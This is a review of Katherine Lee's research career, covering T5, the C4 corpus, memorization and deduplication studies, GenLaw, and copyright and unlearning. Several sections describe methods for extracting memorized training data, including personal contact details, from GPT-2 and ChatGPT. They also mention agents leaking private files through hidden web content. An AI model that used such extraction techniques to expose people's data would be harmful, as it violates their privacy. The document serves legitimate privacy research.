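# Katherine Lee's career in AI research: Google Brain, Google DeepMind, GenLaw and OpenAI

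## Her career in outline and her work on T5 at Google Brain

Katherine Lee is a machine-learning researcher at OpenAI. She works on the security and privacy of generative AI and on the legal questions raised by its training data. She is best known for measuring how much of that data a language model can reproduce. She also runs the GenLaw Center, which brings computer scientists and lawyers together.

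Lee studied operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocation, as an undergraduate at Princeton, where she also learned about how brains perceive the world from Jonathan Pillow and Uri Hasson. According to her website, she worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, from 2017 to 2023 and at Google DeepMind from 2023 to 2025, and then joined OpenAI. The 2023 change came from Google's merger of Brain with its London laboratory, DeepMind, so her employer stayed the same. Her doctoral study at Cornell overlapped with her time at Google. A speaker biography for her October 2023 appearance at Silicon Flatirons, a technology-policy center in Colorado, describes her as a Cornell PhD candidate.

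Lee joined Google Brain through its residency, a one-year program that taught research to people without the usual doctorate in the field. In *Writing a Google AI Residency Cover Letter*, Lee and Eysenbach (2019) say they were residents in the 2017–2018 class and that Lee had stayed on. The guide advises candidates to explain what an earlier field, such as physics or philosophy, could bring to research at Google. The program changed its name around the time of her residency, and Google (2017) told applicants that the AI Residency was formerly the Google Brain Residency.

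### The terms her work depends on

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A simple procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The text a model learns from is called its training data. During training, a computer compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually come next and adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behavior, to make the right tokens slightly more probable. The first and largest stage of training, called pre-training, uses general text. Fine-tuning is a later stage that adapts the model to a particular use.

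A model can retain particular training examples closely enough to reproduce them, even though training isn't designed to store copies. Researchers call this memorization. Extraction means getting a model to output training data that it has memorized. A passage may be recoverable even if no one has yet found a prompt that produces it, so a failed extraction is weak evidence that the model memorized nothing. A correct answer isn't always memorization in this sense. Thousands of web pages give the capital of France, and a model can learn the fact without retaining any one of them. But if it completes a private person's telephone number that appeared on only one page, it has retained at least that line of the page.

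### Hallucinations in machine translation

The earliest of the selected papers on Lee's site is *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018). In it, Lee, Orhan Firat, Ashish Agarwal, Clara Fannjiang and David Sussillo studied translation programs that occasionally produced output "completely untethered from the source material". They called such output a hallucination. The word now covers almost any confident falsehood from a chatbot, but they used it in a narrower sense that a program could check. The paper was accepted at IRASL, a December 2018 workshop in Montreal on the interpretability and robustness of audio, speech and language systems, whose list of accepted papers names Lee first.

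*Hallucination*, an online summary of this line of research, describes how the team provoked hallucinations in German-to-English translation. The researchers first discarded sentences that the program translated badly, so that ordinary errors would not count as hallucinations. They then inserted one token into each remaining sentence, at the beginning, at the end, just before the end or at a random point in the middle. The token could be a common word, a rare word, a word of medium frequency or a punctuation mark. Finally, they compared the new translation with the old one using a version of BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap, reweighted to give credit for almost any shared word. They recorded a hallucination if the score was 0.01 or less.

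With a small version of the design behind Google's own translation system, the search found a hallucination for 73% of the test sentences when the program always chose the likeliest next token, and for 48% when it used beam search, which considers several candidate translations before choosing one. Some of the outputs were fluent English about something else. Others repeated themselves, stayed largely in German or jumped to the end of the sentence. These percentages measure how many sentences a deliberate search could break, and a user typing ordinary German would have met the problem far less often. Still, a human translator would hardly notice one stray token.

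The team made a disturbed copy of every training sentence, which doubled the training data, and trained the program on both versions. Of the methods they tried, this gave the lowest rate of hallucination. A network built so that it could not behave chaotically did worse than the original. *Hallucination* reports that the program trained on disturbed sentences best resisted the kinds and positions of token it had met in training. The researchers also tried a very small Transformer, the newer network design that most language models now use, and could still make it hallucinate about 15% of the time. That is much lower than the original network's 73%, but the small Transformer was also a slightly worse translator, so the comparison between designs is rough.

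Lee describes her broad interest as finding out when models are brittle and finding "knobs" that change their behavior. The 2018 paper already did both, using an inserted token to expose brittleness and altered training data as the knob. Lee and colleagues found signs of hallucination in the program's attention (the weight it gives each source word) and in the stability of the part that writes the translation, but they did not establish why some sentences led to hallucinations and others did not. Microsoft researchers later used the team's detection method in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) and linked the failures to memorization. Sentences with high memorization scores were the most likely to produce hallucinations when disturbed. The score estimates how much a program's performance on a training example depends on having seen that example, not whether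 the program can recite it. The finding is a correlation, but it suggests that brittleness and memorization, the two subjects of Lee's early career, are more closely related than they appear.

### T5: one format for every task

Lee's next large project treated translation as one language task among many. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) introduced a family of models called T5 and used it to test which of the field's many recent ideas worked as well as people believed. The preprint appeared in October 2019 and the journal version in 2020. "Transfer learning" means pre-training a model on general text and then fine-tuning it for a specific task. By 2019 it had produced so many new methods, each with its own data and its own network, that it was hard to tell which differences mattered.

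The team first put every task into the same form, with text as both input and output. To translate "That is good." into German, the model received "translate English to German: That is good." and learned to write "Das ist gut." For a test of inference, it received the premise "I hate pigeons" with the hypothesis "My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity" and had to write the single word "entailment". The team also turned numbers into text. On a task that asks how similar two sentences are, they rounded a score of 2.57 to the nearest 0.2 and trained the model to write "2.6". A model could give an absurd answer in this format, such as "hamburger" to the inference question. The team counted any such answer as wrong, but never saw one.

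The team credited forerunners of the format. It let them use one model, one training objective and one way of producing answers for every task, so they could change one part of the setup and see the effect across all the tasks. Their baseline model had about 220 million parameters and was pre-trained by filling in blanks. From "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", the program might remove "for inviting" and "last", leave a placeholder at each gap and train the model to supply the missing words.

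Pre-training raised the baseline's score on GLUE, a collection of tests of language understanding, from 66.22 to 83.28. It made almost no difference on English-to-French translation, where plenty of task-specific data existed. Pre-training a model to fill in blanks worked better than pre-training it to predict the next word, but the many variants of the fill-in-the-blank exercise produced similar results. An encoder-decoder, which reads the whole input with one stack of layers and writes the answer with another, beat the single-stack designs with a similar amount of computation. The authors acknowledge that changing one thing at a time can miss changes that help only in combination. Repeating every experiment was also too expensive, so they trained the baseline ten times and assumed that the random variation across those runs held for the other experiments.

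### C4 and the case for filtered web text

To test the effect of data, the team needed a great deal of it. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, yields about 20 terabytes of text a month, most of it menus, error messages, duplicates and gibberish. Starting from the crawl of April 2019, the team applied a set of blunt rules:

- Keep only lines that end in a punctuation mark and have at least five words, and drop pages with fewer than three sentences.
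- Drop any page containing a word from a published list of obscenities, the dummy text "lorem ipsum", or a curly bracket, which usually means computer code.
- Delete lines that mention JavaScript, cookies, a privacy policy or terms of use.
- Where the same three-sentence span occurs more than once, keep one copy.
- Keep only pages that a language detector classes as English with a probability of at least 0.99.

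About 750 gigabytes remained, which the team named the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, and released for others to use. The October 2019 preprint by Raffel and colleagues omits several of the filtering rules, including the minimum lengths and the deletion of policy notices. The later version thanks a reader, Jeffrey Li, for pointing out missing details about how the team had made C4.

Filtering the text improved the results. A model trained on the unfiltered text, about 6.1 terabytes, did worse than the baseline on all seven main scores, although the gaps in summarization and translation were small. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, it scored 68.04 against 71.36. The evidence for using a large collection was less direct, because some much smaller collections gave better results than C4. A model trained on 20 gigabytes of Wikipedia and books scored 73.24 on SuperGLUE. Raffel and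 colleagues traced nearly all of that gain to one reading test that draws heavily on fiction, which training on books had helped the model with.

The team's main argument for a large corpus was that a long training run on a small one repeats the same text, hundreds of times if the corpus is 20 gigabytes. They measured the effect of repetition by cutting C4 down while keeping the total amount of training the same. The SQuAD column gives the share of questions about Wikipedia passages that the model answered exactly right.

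| Times the model saw the data | SQuAD | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| No repetition | 80.88 | 71.36 |
| 64 | 80.97 | 72.03 |
| 256 | 79.78 | 69.97 |
| 1,024 | 76.27 | 64.76 |
| 4,096 | 70.92 | 59.29 |

Repeating the training text 64 times did no visible harm. With more repetitions, the model's scores fell, while its errors on the training text became much smaller. Lee and her coauthors thought the model might be memorizing the text, and they suspected that larger models would be more prone to this.

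### The largest model, and who did what

For the final experiments, the team combined the choices that had worked and trained models of up to 11 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens. The largest model set new records on 18 of the 24 tasks. It raised the record from 89.4 to 90.3 on GLUE and from 84.6 to 88.9 on SuperGLUE, where the human score was 89.8. It set no record in translation, and the team thought that pre-training only on English might be part of the reason. Size accounted for most of the improvement but not all of it, since the 220-million-parameter version of T5 also beat the original baseline after both had trained on the same number of tokens.

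These scores are from 2019, and an 11-billion-parameter model is now small. The text-in, text-out format lasted better than the rest of the design. Developers mostly moved to single-stack models, which can take on a new task from an instruction or a few examples in the prompt, without task-specific fine-tuning. Google Research's list of Lee's papers includes PaLM (2022), a 540-billion-parameter model that was an early landmark of that change.

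Lee shares equal first authorship of the T5 paper with Colin Raffel, Noam Shazeer and Adam Roberts. An appendix lists their contributions. Lee coordinated experiments, wrote and updated documentation, ran experiments that helped to design the baseline, and contributed to many parts of the code. Raffel designed the project's scope, wrote the paper and ran most of the reported experiments. Shazeer contributed ideas including the text-to-text framework. Roberts oversaw the engineering and created the C4 corpus, after Peter Liu had prototyped an early version. Calling Lee a "co-creator of T5" might therefore wrongly suggest that she invented the text-to-text format or built the corpus. She helped to carry out a very large comparison and to make it usable by others.

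### What the model kept

Roberts and Raffel (2020), in *Exploring Transfer Learning with T5*, reported a follow-up in which T5 answered trivia questions without access to any reference text, so its answers had to come from its parameters. The largest model gave the exact answer to 50.1% of the questions in the TriviaQA collection and to a little over a third in two others. The T5 team also lost to the model in a pub quiz.

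That result is attractive if the retained material is general knowledge, but the same web pages hold other material too. C4's rules select for tidy English prose, and none of them checks for personal details or who owns a text. The rule about policy notices even deletes the line that mentions the terms of use but can keep the rest of the page. In the T5 paper, Lee and her co-authors treated memorization as a threat to test scores, to be avoided with more data and less repetition. They inferred it from falling training error and did not try to extract any passages, so their experiments could not show whether T5 would reproduce a particular person's words. Repetition was also harder to avoid than it seemed, since the rule against duplicates caught only identical three-sentence spans, and Lee and other colleagues later found many near-copies still in C4.

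## What her research found about memorized training data

From 2020 on, Lee and her co-authors set out to measure memorization directly. They argue that researchers can quantify it, and that the amount depends on developers' choices, such as model size and how thoroughly they clean the training data. They also argue that a model may have memorized training data even if it never seems to repeat it. Lee did much of this work with Nicholas Carlini, then at Google, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, and Daphne Ippolito, who studies computer-generated text and was at both Google and the University of Pennsylvania.

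### Extracting text from GPT-2

In 2020 many researchers assumed that a large model would leak little of its training data unless it overfitted, meaning that it predicted its training text much better than new text. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption by attacking OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-2 barely overfitted, with an error on training text only about 10% lower than on new text. Lee was one of the paper's twelve authors and is credited with work on the figures and the writing.

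The team had GPT-2 generate 600,000 samples. The most productive method started each sample with five to ten tokens from a web page. Picking out the copied samples was harder, because GPT-2 gave high probability not only to memorized text but also to repetitive strings such as "I love you. I love you". The team therefore looked for text that GPT-2 predicted far better than a second method did. One such method was zlib, a file-compression program that shrinks repetitive text easily but can do little with a random string of letters and digits. If GPT-2 gives such a string high probability, the string was probably in its training data.

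The researchers chose 1,800 GPT-2 samples that were likely to be memorized, searched for them on the web and had OpenAI check them against the training data. They confirmed that 604 were memorized. Most were text such as news headlines, software licenses and log files, but 46 contained people's names in text that was not news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. One sample included a person's full name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. GPT-2 also reproduced usernames from a chat that appeared in only one training document.

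A string that appears in only one document can still be repeated many times in training. GPT-2 went through its training data about 12 times, and each random string that the team traced to a single document occurred at least ten times in that document. In one document full of Reddit links, the largest GPT-2 reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times, or roughly 400 exposures during training. The smallest version reproduced none of the links without extra help.

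The wording of the prompt mattered too. Given "3.14159", GPT-2 correctly continued pi for 25 digits, but given "pi is 3.14159" it managed 799.

### Removing the duplicates

If repetition in training data causes memorization, removing repeated text should reduce it. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues tested this on C4, a web text dataset that the T5 team had cleaned with a simpler rule against duplicates. Lee and Ippolito contributed equally. Lee trained the models and generated and evaluated their text, Ippolito searched for near-copies, and Carlini searched for exact copies.

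The exact search finds any passage of 50 tokens that occurs more than once. Comparing every pair of pages would take far too long, so the program joins the whole dataset into one string and sorts all its endings alphabetically. For "banana", the sorted endings are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Endings that begin with the same letters are next to each other, so one pass through the list finds every repeat. The search for near-copies compares whole pages by the short runs of tokens they share, then checks how many edits would turn one into the other. It catches travel advertisements that differ only in the city and the month.

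About 3% of the pages in C4 were near-copies, and about 7% of its tokens were in repeated passages. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times. The team trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions, then generated 100,000 samples from each model without a prompt. The table shows the share of the output that was part of a 50-token passage copied from the training data.

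| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-copies of pages removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

After one training pass, models trained on deduplicated data copied about a tenth as much as models trained on the original data, and they predicted new text as well or slightly better. This is the strongest evidence that memorization depends on what developers do, because the team changed the data and kept the model's design the same. The models trained on deduplicated data still copied more when the prompt came from a passage that had duplicates in the original data. Lee and colleagues also counted a copied stock phrase the same as a copied phone number, and they warned that removing repeated text could strip an author's name from their work.

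Deduplication was already common by 2022. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), which introduced an open 20-billion-parameter model, cites Lee's paper and reports that the developers of every known larger model except GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 either deduplicated their data or disclosed too little for anyone to tell.

### Model size, repetition and prompt length

The GPT-2 attack could find only some of the memorized passages. To estimate how many there were, Carlini, Ippolito, Lee and colleagues used models whose training data they could search in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022). They took a passage from the training data, gave the model everything except the last 50 tokens, and had it generate the most likely token at each step. If it produced those 50 tokens exactly, they counted the passage as extractable. Researchers now call this test discoverable extraction.

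The main experiments used GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte dataset. The team chose a sample with many repeated passages because a random one would have contained too few to study. In this sample, a model ten times larger completed 19 percentage points more of the passages. Passages were easier to extract when they had more copies in the training data or when the prompt was longer. The largest model completed 33% of the passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt.

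A good model might guess the right ending without having memorized it, so the team gave the same test to GPT-2, which was trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Guessing therefore explains only a small part of the result. In a random sample of the Pile, the largest GPT-Neo completed only 7% of passages and GPT-2 completed 2%, even with very long prompts. Carlini and colleagues concluded that at least 1% of the Pile was extractable from the largest model but not from GPT-2.

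The pattern was less consistent in other models. Lee's deduplicated models memorized about a third as much as the original among passages with fewer than 35 copies, but deduplication did not help for passages with more than about 100, perhaps because the search had missed some near-copies. T5, which learned by filling in blanks, perfectly restored 3.5% of passages with 100 copies, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 53.6%, though the tests differ and the comparison is rough. Meta's 66-billion-parameter OPT model memorized a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo. OPT's developers had deduplicated its data, but that data also differed from the Pile, and the team could not tell which of these mattered. Larger models memorize more than smaller ones in the same family, but size is a poor guide to differences between families.

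Developers can also try to block copied text as the model writes. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Lee, Carlini and others argued that exact matching is useful for finding undeniable cases of memorization but cannot identify all of it by itself. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Lee and her colleagues showed that outsiders could extract training data from ChatGPT, a commercial product.

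### What happens when someone asks again

Lee became a team lead at Google DeepMind, where she helped to develop a measure of memorization that allows for repeated attempts. The standard test, discoverable extraction, gives a yes-or-no result from one attempt in which the model always chooses the most likely token. Chatbots usually choose with some randomness, and a user can ask again. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a memorized passage that the standard test misses. The model predicted 36 tokens correctly, but the next correct token was only its second choice, so the test's output diverged from the passage. When the model chose tokens with some randomness, it produced the whole 50-token ending 16.2% of the time.

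The new measure starts with the probability *q* that one query produces the passage. The chance that it never appears in *n* independent queries is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If a passage has a 1% chance of appearing per query, 100 queries give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634, or about a 63% chance. Reaching a 90% chance takes 230 queries.

Researchers can calculate the chance that a model will produce a passage without running all those queries. They feed the passage to the model once and multiply the probabilities of each correct next token. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of about 91%, the whole passage has roughly a 1% chance, so a model can assign a high probability to every token and still seldom produce the whole passage.

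Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia, another family of open models, on 10,000 examples from the Pile's collection of emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. The standard test extracted 1.3% of them from a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and allowing unlimited queries raised the figure to 9.04%. To check that the model was not producing the emails by luck, the team also tried emails from outside its training data. Requiring a 90% chance of success, they found 4.4% of the training emails and 0.3% of the others after 500,000 queries.

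The standard test can also exaggerate the risk. If someone can ask only a few times and needs to be nearly certain of success, the new measure is close to zero. The authors set no universal threshold, since a single leaked credit card number can do harm, unlike a stock phrase. An attacker who gets several possible card numbers can often check them elsewhere.

### Text that people meant for the public

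These experiments all count reproduced text, which is not the same as counting privacy violations. In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022), Brown, Lee and colleagues argue that privacy depends on context. They draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that sharing information is acceptable if it follows the norms of the setting it came from. The person whose contact details GPT-2 reproduced had posted them publicly online for a software project, but may not have wanted a chatbot to give them to strangers.

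The paper then applies this idea to the usual protections. Filters can remove a phone number in a standard format, but they are less reliable at catching a secret told in ordinary prose. If Alice tells Bob that she is divorcing and Bob tells Charlie, deleting everything Alice wrote leaves her secret in Bob's message. Deduplication also misses the secret, because Bob uses different words.

Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee, offers little protection in the same example. It requires that adding or removing one record change the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of *e* to the power ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε at 0.1, that factor is about 1.1. But if *k* people's records contain the secret, the exponent becomes *k*ε. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, leaked files on shell companies, for over a year before publication.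 If 300 of their records contained the secret, the limit would be *e*³⁰, or about ten trillion, which is too weak to be useful, although the actual leak could be far smaller.

Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly intended for public use. A user could then adapt a model to private messages on their own device. Their argument against relying on filters is convincing, but their proposed rule is harder to apply because a web page rarely states its intended audience. They admit that separating such text and getting proper consent would be difficult. They did not train a model this way, so they have no evidence of how well it would work. *Hubble* (2025), which introduced a set of models for studying memorization, accepts their point about public data but notes that privacy law in practice balances people's rights against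 commercial interests.

### Whether researchers are counting the wrong thing

Niloofar Mireshghallah, one of Lee's co-authors on the 2022 paper, later argued that researchers focus too much on verbatim recall while people lose their privacy in ways that don't require a model to have memorized anything. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025), which Lee did not co-write, notes that companies keep conversations for years and that software agents can pass private files to attackers. In one case, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's pet cat, the sort of detail people use to recover passwords, in a hidden comment on a web page.

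A review of 1,322 privacy papers from 2016 to 2025 found that 48.4% dealt with leaks of training data. Another 43.6% dealt with protecting users' conversations, mostly through private or decentralized computing. The remaining 8% covered agents, inference about individuals and the gathering of scattered facts. This is good evidence that those last three topics are neglected, but it does not support the claim that researchers fixate "almost exclusively" on memorization, since more than half the papers were about something else.

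Mireshghallah and Li also call the verbatim copying of pre-training data overrated, and say the GPT-2 paper showed that it poses no significant risk. That paper describes extraction as a practical threat, but says the attack on GPT-2 did little damage because the data was already public. The later finding that models rarely memorize text seen only once in pre-training supports their case better. They take fine-tuning more seriously because it often involves several passes over a small, sensitive dataset.

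Mireshghallah and Li cite a paper on that risk that Mireshghallah co-wrote with Lee, *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025). The researchers inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 and two newer models on the result. They then gave each model 25,000 short prompts from the web and looked for the addresses in its output. Some addresses appeared only after the model had trained further on other people's data. When the researchers removed the later text that shared names with 177 such addresses and repeated the training, all but 10 of the addresses stopped appearing.

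Adding or removing one person's data could also expose someone else's. When the team doubled the number of addresses in the fine-tuning data, the number they could extract rose from 57 to 283. Part of the increase came from addresses that were already in the data. In another experiment, they deleted every address they had extracted and retrained the model, which then produced addresses they had not extracted before. After four rounds, the same prompts extracted no addresses.

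These results support Lee's view that a clean test on one day proves little, but they come from fairly small models and only one kind of personal data. Borkar and colleagues count any address that appears in both the training data and the output, so they would also count one that the model guessed from a name and a common format. Whether the model guessed or memorized an address may matter little to the person it belongs to, but counting both means the results don't establish how much the model memorized.

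### Whether extraction shows that a model stores records

Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics, a policy research group, challenges the legal use of these findings. In *LLMs Are Not Databases* (2026), Stout argues that a model holds statistical relationships, not retrievable records about people, and that privacy law should focus on what the model discloses. Lee's papers describe largely the same mechanism. The probabilistic-extraction paper and *Privacy Ripple Effects* say that models do not contain copies of their training data in the ordinary sense, but can generate parts of it under some conditions. Whether a model counts as a copy under copyright law is a separate question.

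Stout's claim that extraction is rare is weaker. He reports the GPT-2 result as 604 extractions in 600,000 samples, "about a 0.1% rate". But the researchers inspected only 1,800 of those samples, and they called 0.1% an "extremely loose lower bound". A third of the inspected samples were memorized, but the team had picked the ones most likely to be, so the true rate can't be determined from this experiment. Stout also says that confirming a match required access to the underlying data, but someone who extracts a phone number can check it by calling.

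His argument is stronger for recent models. He cites developers' tests in which models completed about 1% to 4% of sampled passages, and he credits deduplication with much of the improvement, as Lee's experiments would suggest. But those tests give the model one attempt and mostly use ordinary text, so they provide little evidence about what a determined user could extract or whether a model would reveal a particular person's address.

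*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes the test itself. The paper examined typical strings that earlier work had counted as memorized by a Pythia model and found licenses, code, book passages and predictable patterns, but no sensitive personal data. A model trained on entirely different text could complete most of them. The paper concludes that such tests overstate the privacy risk. Lee and her colleagues had partly allowed for this in 2022 by using GPT-2 as a comparison, and the private contact details in the first attack show that sensitive cases exist. Still, a model's overall extraction rate is a poor estimate of how many people it could expose.

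*TRAP* (2026) proposes a more direct test, which measures memorization on the sensitive passages themselves, compares them with similar passages the model has not seen, and uses an untrained model as the baseline. In one experiment on a set of essays, memorization rose from the start of training, while the model was still getting better at predicting new text. Stopping at the point of best performance, as developers commonly do, would not have prevented it. The paper also found that the model memorized a type of text more when it made up a smaller share of the training data, so a low average could hide a high risk for people whose text was unusual.

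## Cornell, GenLaw and the copyright supply chain

Lee did much of her memorization research while she was also a doctoral student. GenLaw (2023), the website of the first workshop she helped organize on generative AI and law, lists her as a PhD candidate in computer science at Cornell University. It is unclear whether she finished the degree. Her public biographies give no adviser, dates of study or dissertation, and her website mentions her undergraduate studies but no doctorate.

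Several of Lee's closest collaborators on legal questions were also at Cornell. A. Feder Cooper was a PhD candidate in her department, James Grimmelmann teaches internet law at Cornell Law School and Cornell Tech, and David Mimno is a professor of information science. Lee and Mimno co-wrote *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2024) with nine others. The paper measured how the age, subject coverage, quality and toxicity of training data affect language models. Lee had faced the same choices about training data at Google Brain, where the T5 team made them using a short list of filtering rules.

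### How GenLaw began

By the summer of 2023, artists, authors and programmers were suing AI companies over training data, and some of the suits relied on the kind of memorization that Lee had measured. She, Cooper, Grimmelmann, Mimno and four others organized GenLaw, a workshop on generative AI and law, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Honolulu on July 29. They told fellow researchers that the coming rulings would define their ability to acquire training data and their responsibilities to the people it came from.

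According to *GenLaw*, the notes Grimmelmann published on his blog, Lee and Cooper opened the day with two goals. They wanted the two professions to have a common language, starting with agreement on what a "model" is, and some shared research directions. They also pointed out that developers make choices at every step, from picking the data to running the finished product, and that many of those choices have legal consequences.

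The language problem was real. About forty participants met for roundtables the next day, and Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, describe what went wrong. Legal scholars had assumed that "pre-training" meant preparing data before training began, when it is the first stage of training itself. Many technologists, for their part, did not know that "harm" has a specific meaning in law. Cooper and colleagues concluded that the field needed four things:

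- a shared knowledge base, with concepts that experts in both disciplines could use
- a clear account of what generative AI can do that other computer systems cannot
- a logical classification of the legal issues
- a concrete research agenda

Copyright dominated the first day, and Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, questioned why it came first when it does nothing for many vulnerable people. Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, answered that copyright offers unusually generous remedies, up to $150,000 for each infringed work, so people turn to it even when their complaint is about privacy or something else. The workshop report partly supported Ohm's view, concluding that copyright covered only a small part of the issues.

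The exchange brought technical findings into legal argument. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor then representing the image-generation company Stability AI, told the workshop that models sometimes produce near-copies of a work because it appears many times in the training data. He thought better deduplication, the remedy Lee and her colleagues had tested, could solve that problem.

*2nd Workshop on Generative AI and Law (GenLaw '24)* (Lee, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 400 people attended in person. By then Lee and Cooper had co-founded the GenLaw Center, formally the Center for Generative AI, Law, and Policy Research, and the organizers planned to make it a nonprofit. On April 15, 2024, the center co-hosted an event in Washington, D.C., on the gap between what evaluations of generative AI can show and what policymakers want from them. The topics included privacy,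 watermarks and tracing a model's output to particular training data.

The second full workshop, in Vienna on July 27, 2024, turned to European and British law. Speakers included officials working on the European Union's AI Act and a representative of Britain's data-protection regulator. In March 2025 the organizers announced that they had not proposed a workshop for that year because they needed a break, and Lee reposted the announcement on Bluesky. An October 2025 version of her website lists no later GenLaw event. The center's name has continued to appear on research papers, including one on unlearning that Lee helped lead.

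The GenLaw Center's claim that its team has "founded a new research field" is generous. Samuelson told the Honolulu audience that she had written 35 years earlier about who owns computer-generated work. GenLaw's more distinctive contribution was to bring lawyers together with the people who had run the extraction experiments.

### One photograph, eight stages

Lee's main legal work is *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023), a law-review article to which the three authors contributed equally. It divides the making and use of generative AI into eight stages, which they call the generative-AI supply chain. A photograph of a lighthouse could pass through all of them:

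1. Creative work: a photographer takes the picture and owns the copyright.
2. Data: the camera stores it as a JPEG file, and the photographer posts it online with a caption.
3. Training dataset: an organization that collects links to images adds the picture's web address and caption to its list.
4. Pre-training: a company downloads the picture from that address and trains a model on it, along with a vast number of others.
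5. Fine-tuning: someone else takes the finished model and trains it further on seascapes.
6. Deployment: another company builds the fine-tuned model into an app.
7. Generation: a user asks the app for a lighthouse at dusk, and it produces one.
8. Alignment: developers rate the app's output and adjust the model or the software around it, perhaps to make close copies less likely.

The order is loose. Alignment can happen before and after deployment, and someone may collect the generated lighthouse as training data for another model.

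The photographer's complaint depends on the stage of the supply chain. LAION, the nonprofit whose lists supplied images for the Stable Diffusion image generator, published links and captions, so the company that trained the model had to download the pictures itself. LAION released one list under an open license, but Lee and colleagues note that LAION may not have had the right to license the images. LAION's team estimated that 6.1% of the images in its main English-language set had watermarks. A list can also have a copyright separate from the copyright in each picture.

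Generation raises different questions. The new lighthouse image might be nearly identical to the photograph, or it might share only its subject, which nobody owns. If the image is too similar, someone is liable for infringement. Samuelson suggested in Honolulu that the user who wrote the prompt might be the direct infringer. The company could still be indirectly liable if it had the power to control what users did and profited from the infringement.

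These questions also affect one another. Whether an output counts as fair use, the U.S. doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, can depend on how someone assembled the dataset several stages earlier. A developer's liability can depend on prompts that users write years later. Lee and her co-authors therefore hold that the question "does generative AI infringe copyright?" has no single answer. They add that generative AI is a large family of products, some of which cost millions of dollars to train while others take a weekend.

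Later rulings support this argument. In 2025, federal judges in California held that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of copyrighted works in training their models, though in Meta's case the judge stressed that the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their works. A Delaware judge rejected the same defense from Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters's summaries of legal points to build a competing research service. All three companies had copied works for training, but the results differed largely because of what each company was building and what the plaintiffs could show about the market.

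The article does not say who should be liable, a limit the authors acknowledge. They describe outcomes ranging from no copyright liability to shutting generative AI down, and they warn that fair use is no "silver bullet". The article gives judges a good list of questions, but they have to find the answers elsewhere. The analysis covers only U.S. law.

### What unlearning can remove

Suppose the photographer asks the company to take the picture out of a trained model. The company can't simply delete it, as a video site can delete a file, because the effect of each training example is spread across the model's parameters. Many researchers and policymakers have hoped that unlearning would solve this problem, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains why it mostly can't. Lee is one of several first authors, and she and Cooper are the corresponding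 authors. The more than thirty other contributors include Grimmelmann, Lemley and Samuelson.

The paper distinguishes removal, which means eliminating the influence of particular training data on the model, from suppression, which means keeping certain content out of the model's output. People often treat these two aims as one.

The surest way to remove the photograph is to delete it from the dataset and train a new model from scratch, so that nothing in the new model comes from that file. But Lee and her co-authors estimate that training costs six to eight figures in dollars, and thousands of people might make similar requests. Some methods reduce how much training a developer has to repeat. Others adjust the existing model and offer a mathematical proof, under certain assumptions, that the result resembles a retrained one. Researchers designed nearly all methods of this second kind for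 models that sort things into fixed categories, such as cats and dogs, and the methods do not carry over easily to models that generate text or images.

Bogen and colleagues use Spider-Man to show that removing training data does not guarantee what a model will output. Even if a company deleted every copyrighted image of the character and retrained, the new model might still draw something that looks like him, because generative models can combine what they learn from other material. A developer also cannot make a complete list of what to delete, because "Spider-Man" is a concept spread over many pieces of data.

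Suppression acts on the output, for example through a filter that blocks certain images. It takes fewer resources, but no filter can cover every possible request or control what people do with the results.

The law may require either aim. A European who invokes the right to be forgotten, which lets people demand that companies erase their personal data, may not be asking for a change in what a chatbot says. Whether that right applies to trained models at all is still under debate. A copyright owner who objects to near-copies in an app's output may not care how the company trained the model. A company that answers one complaint with a method suited to the other has not complied.
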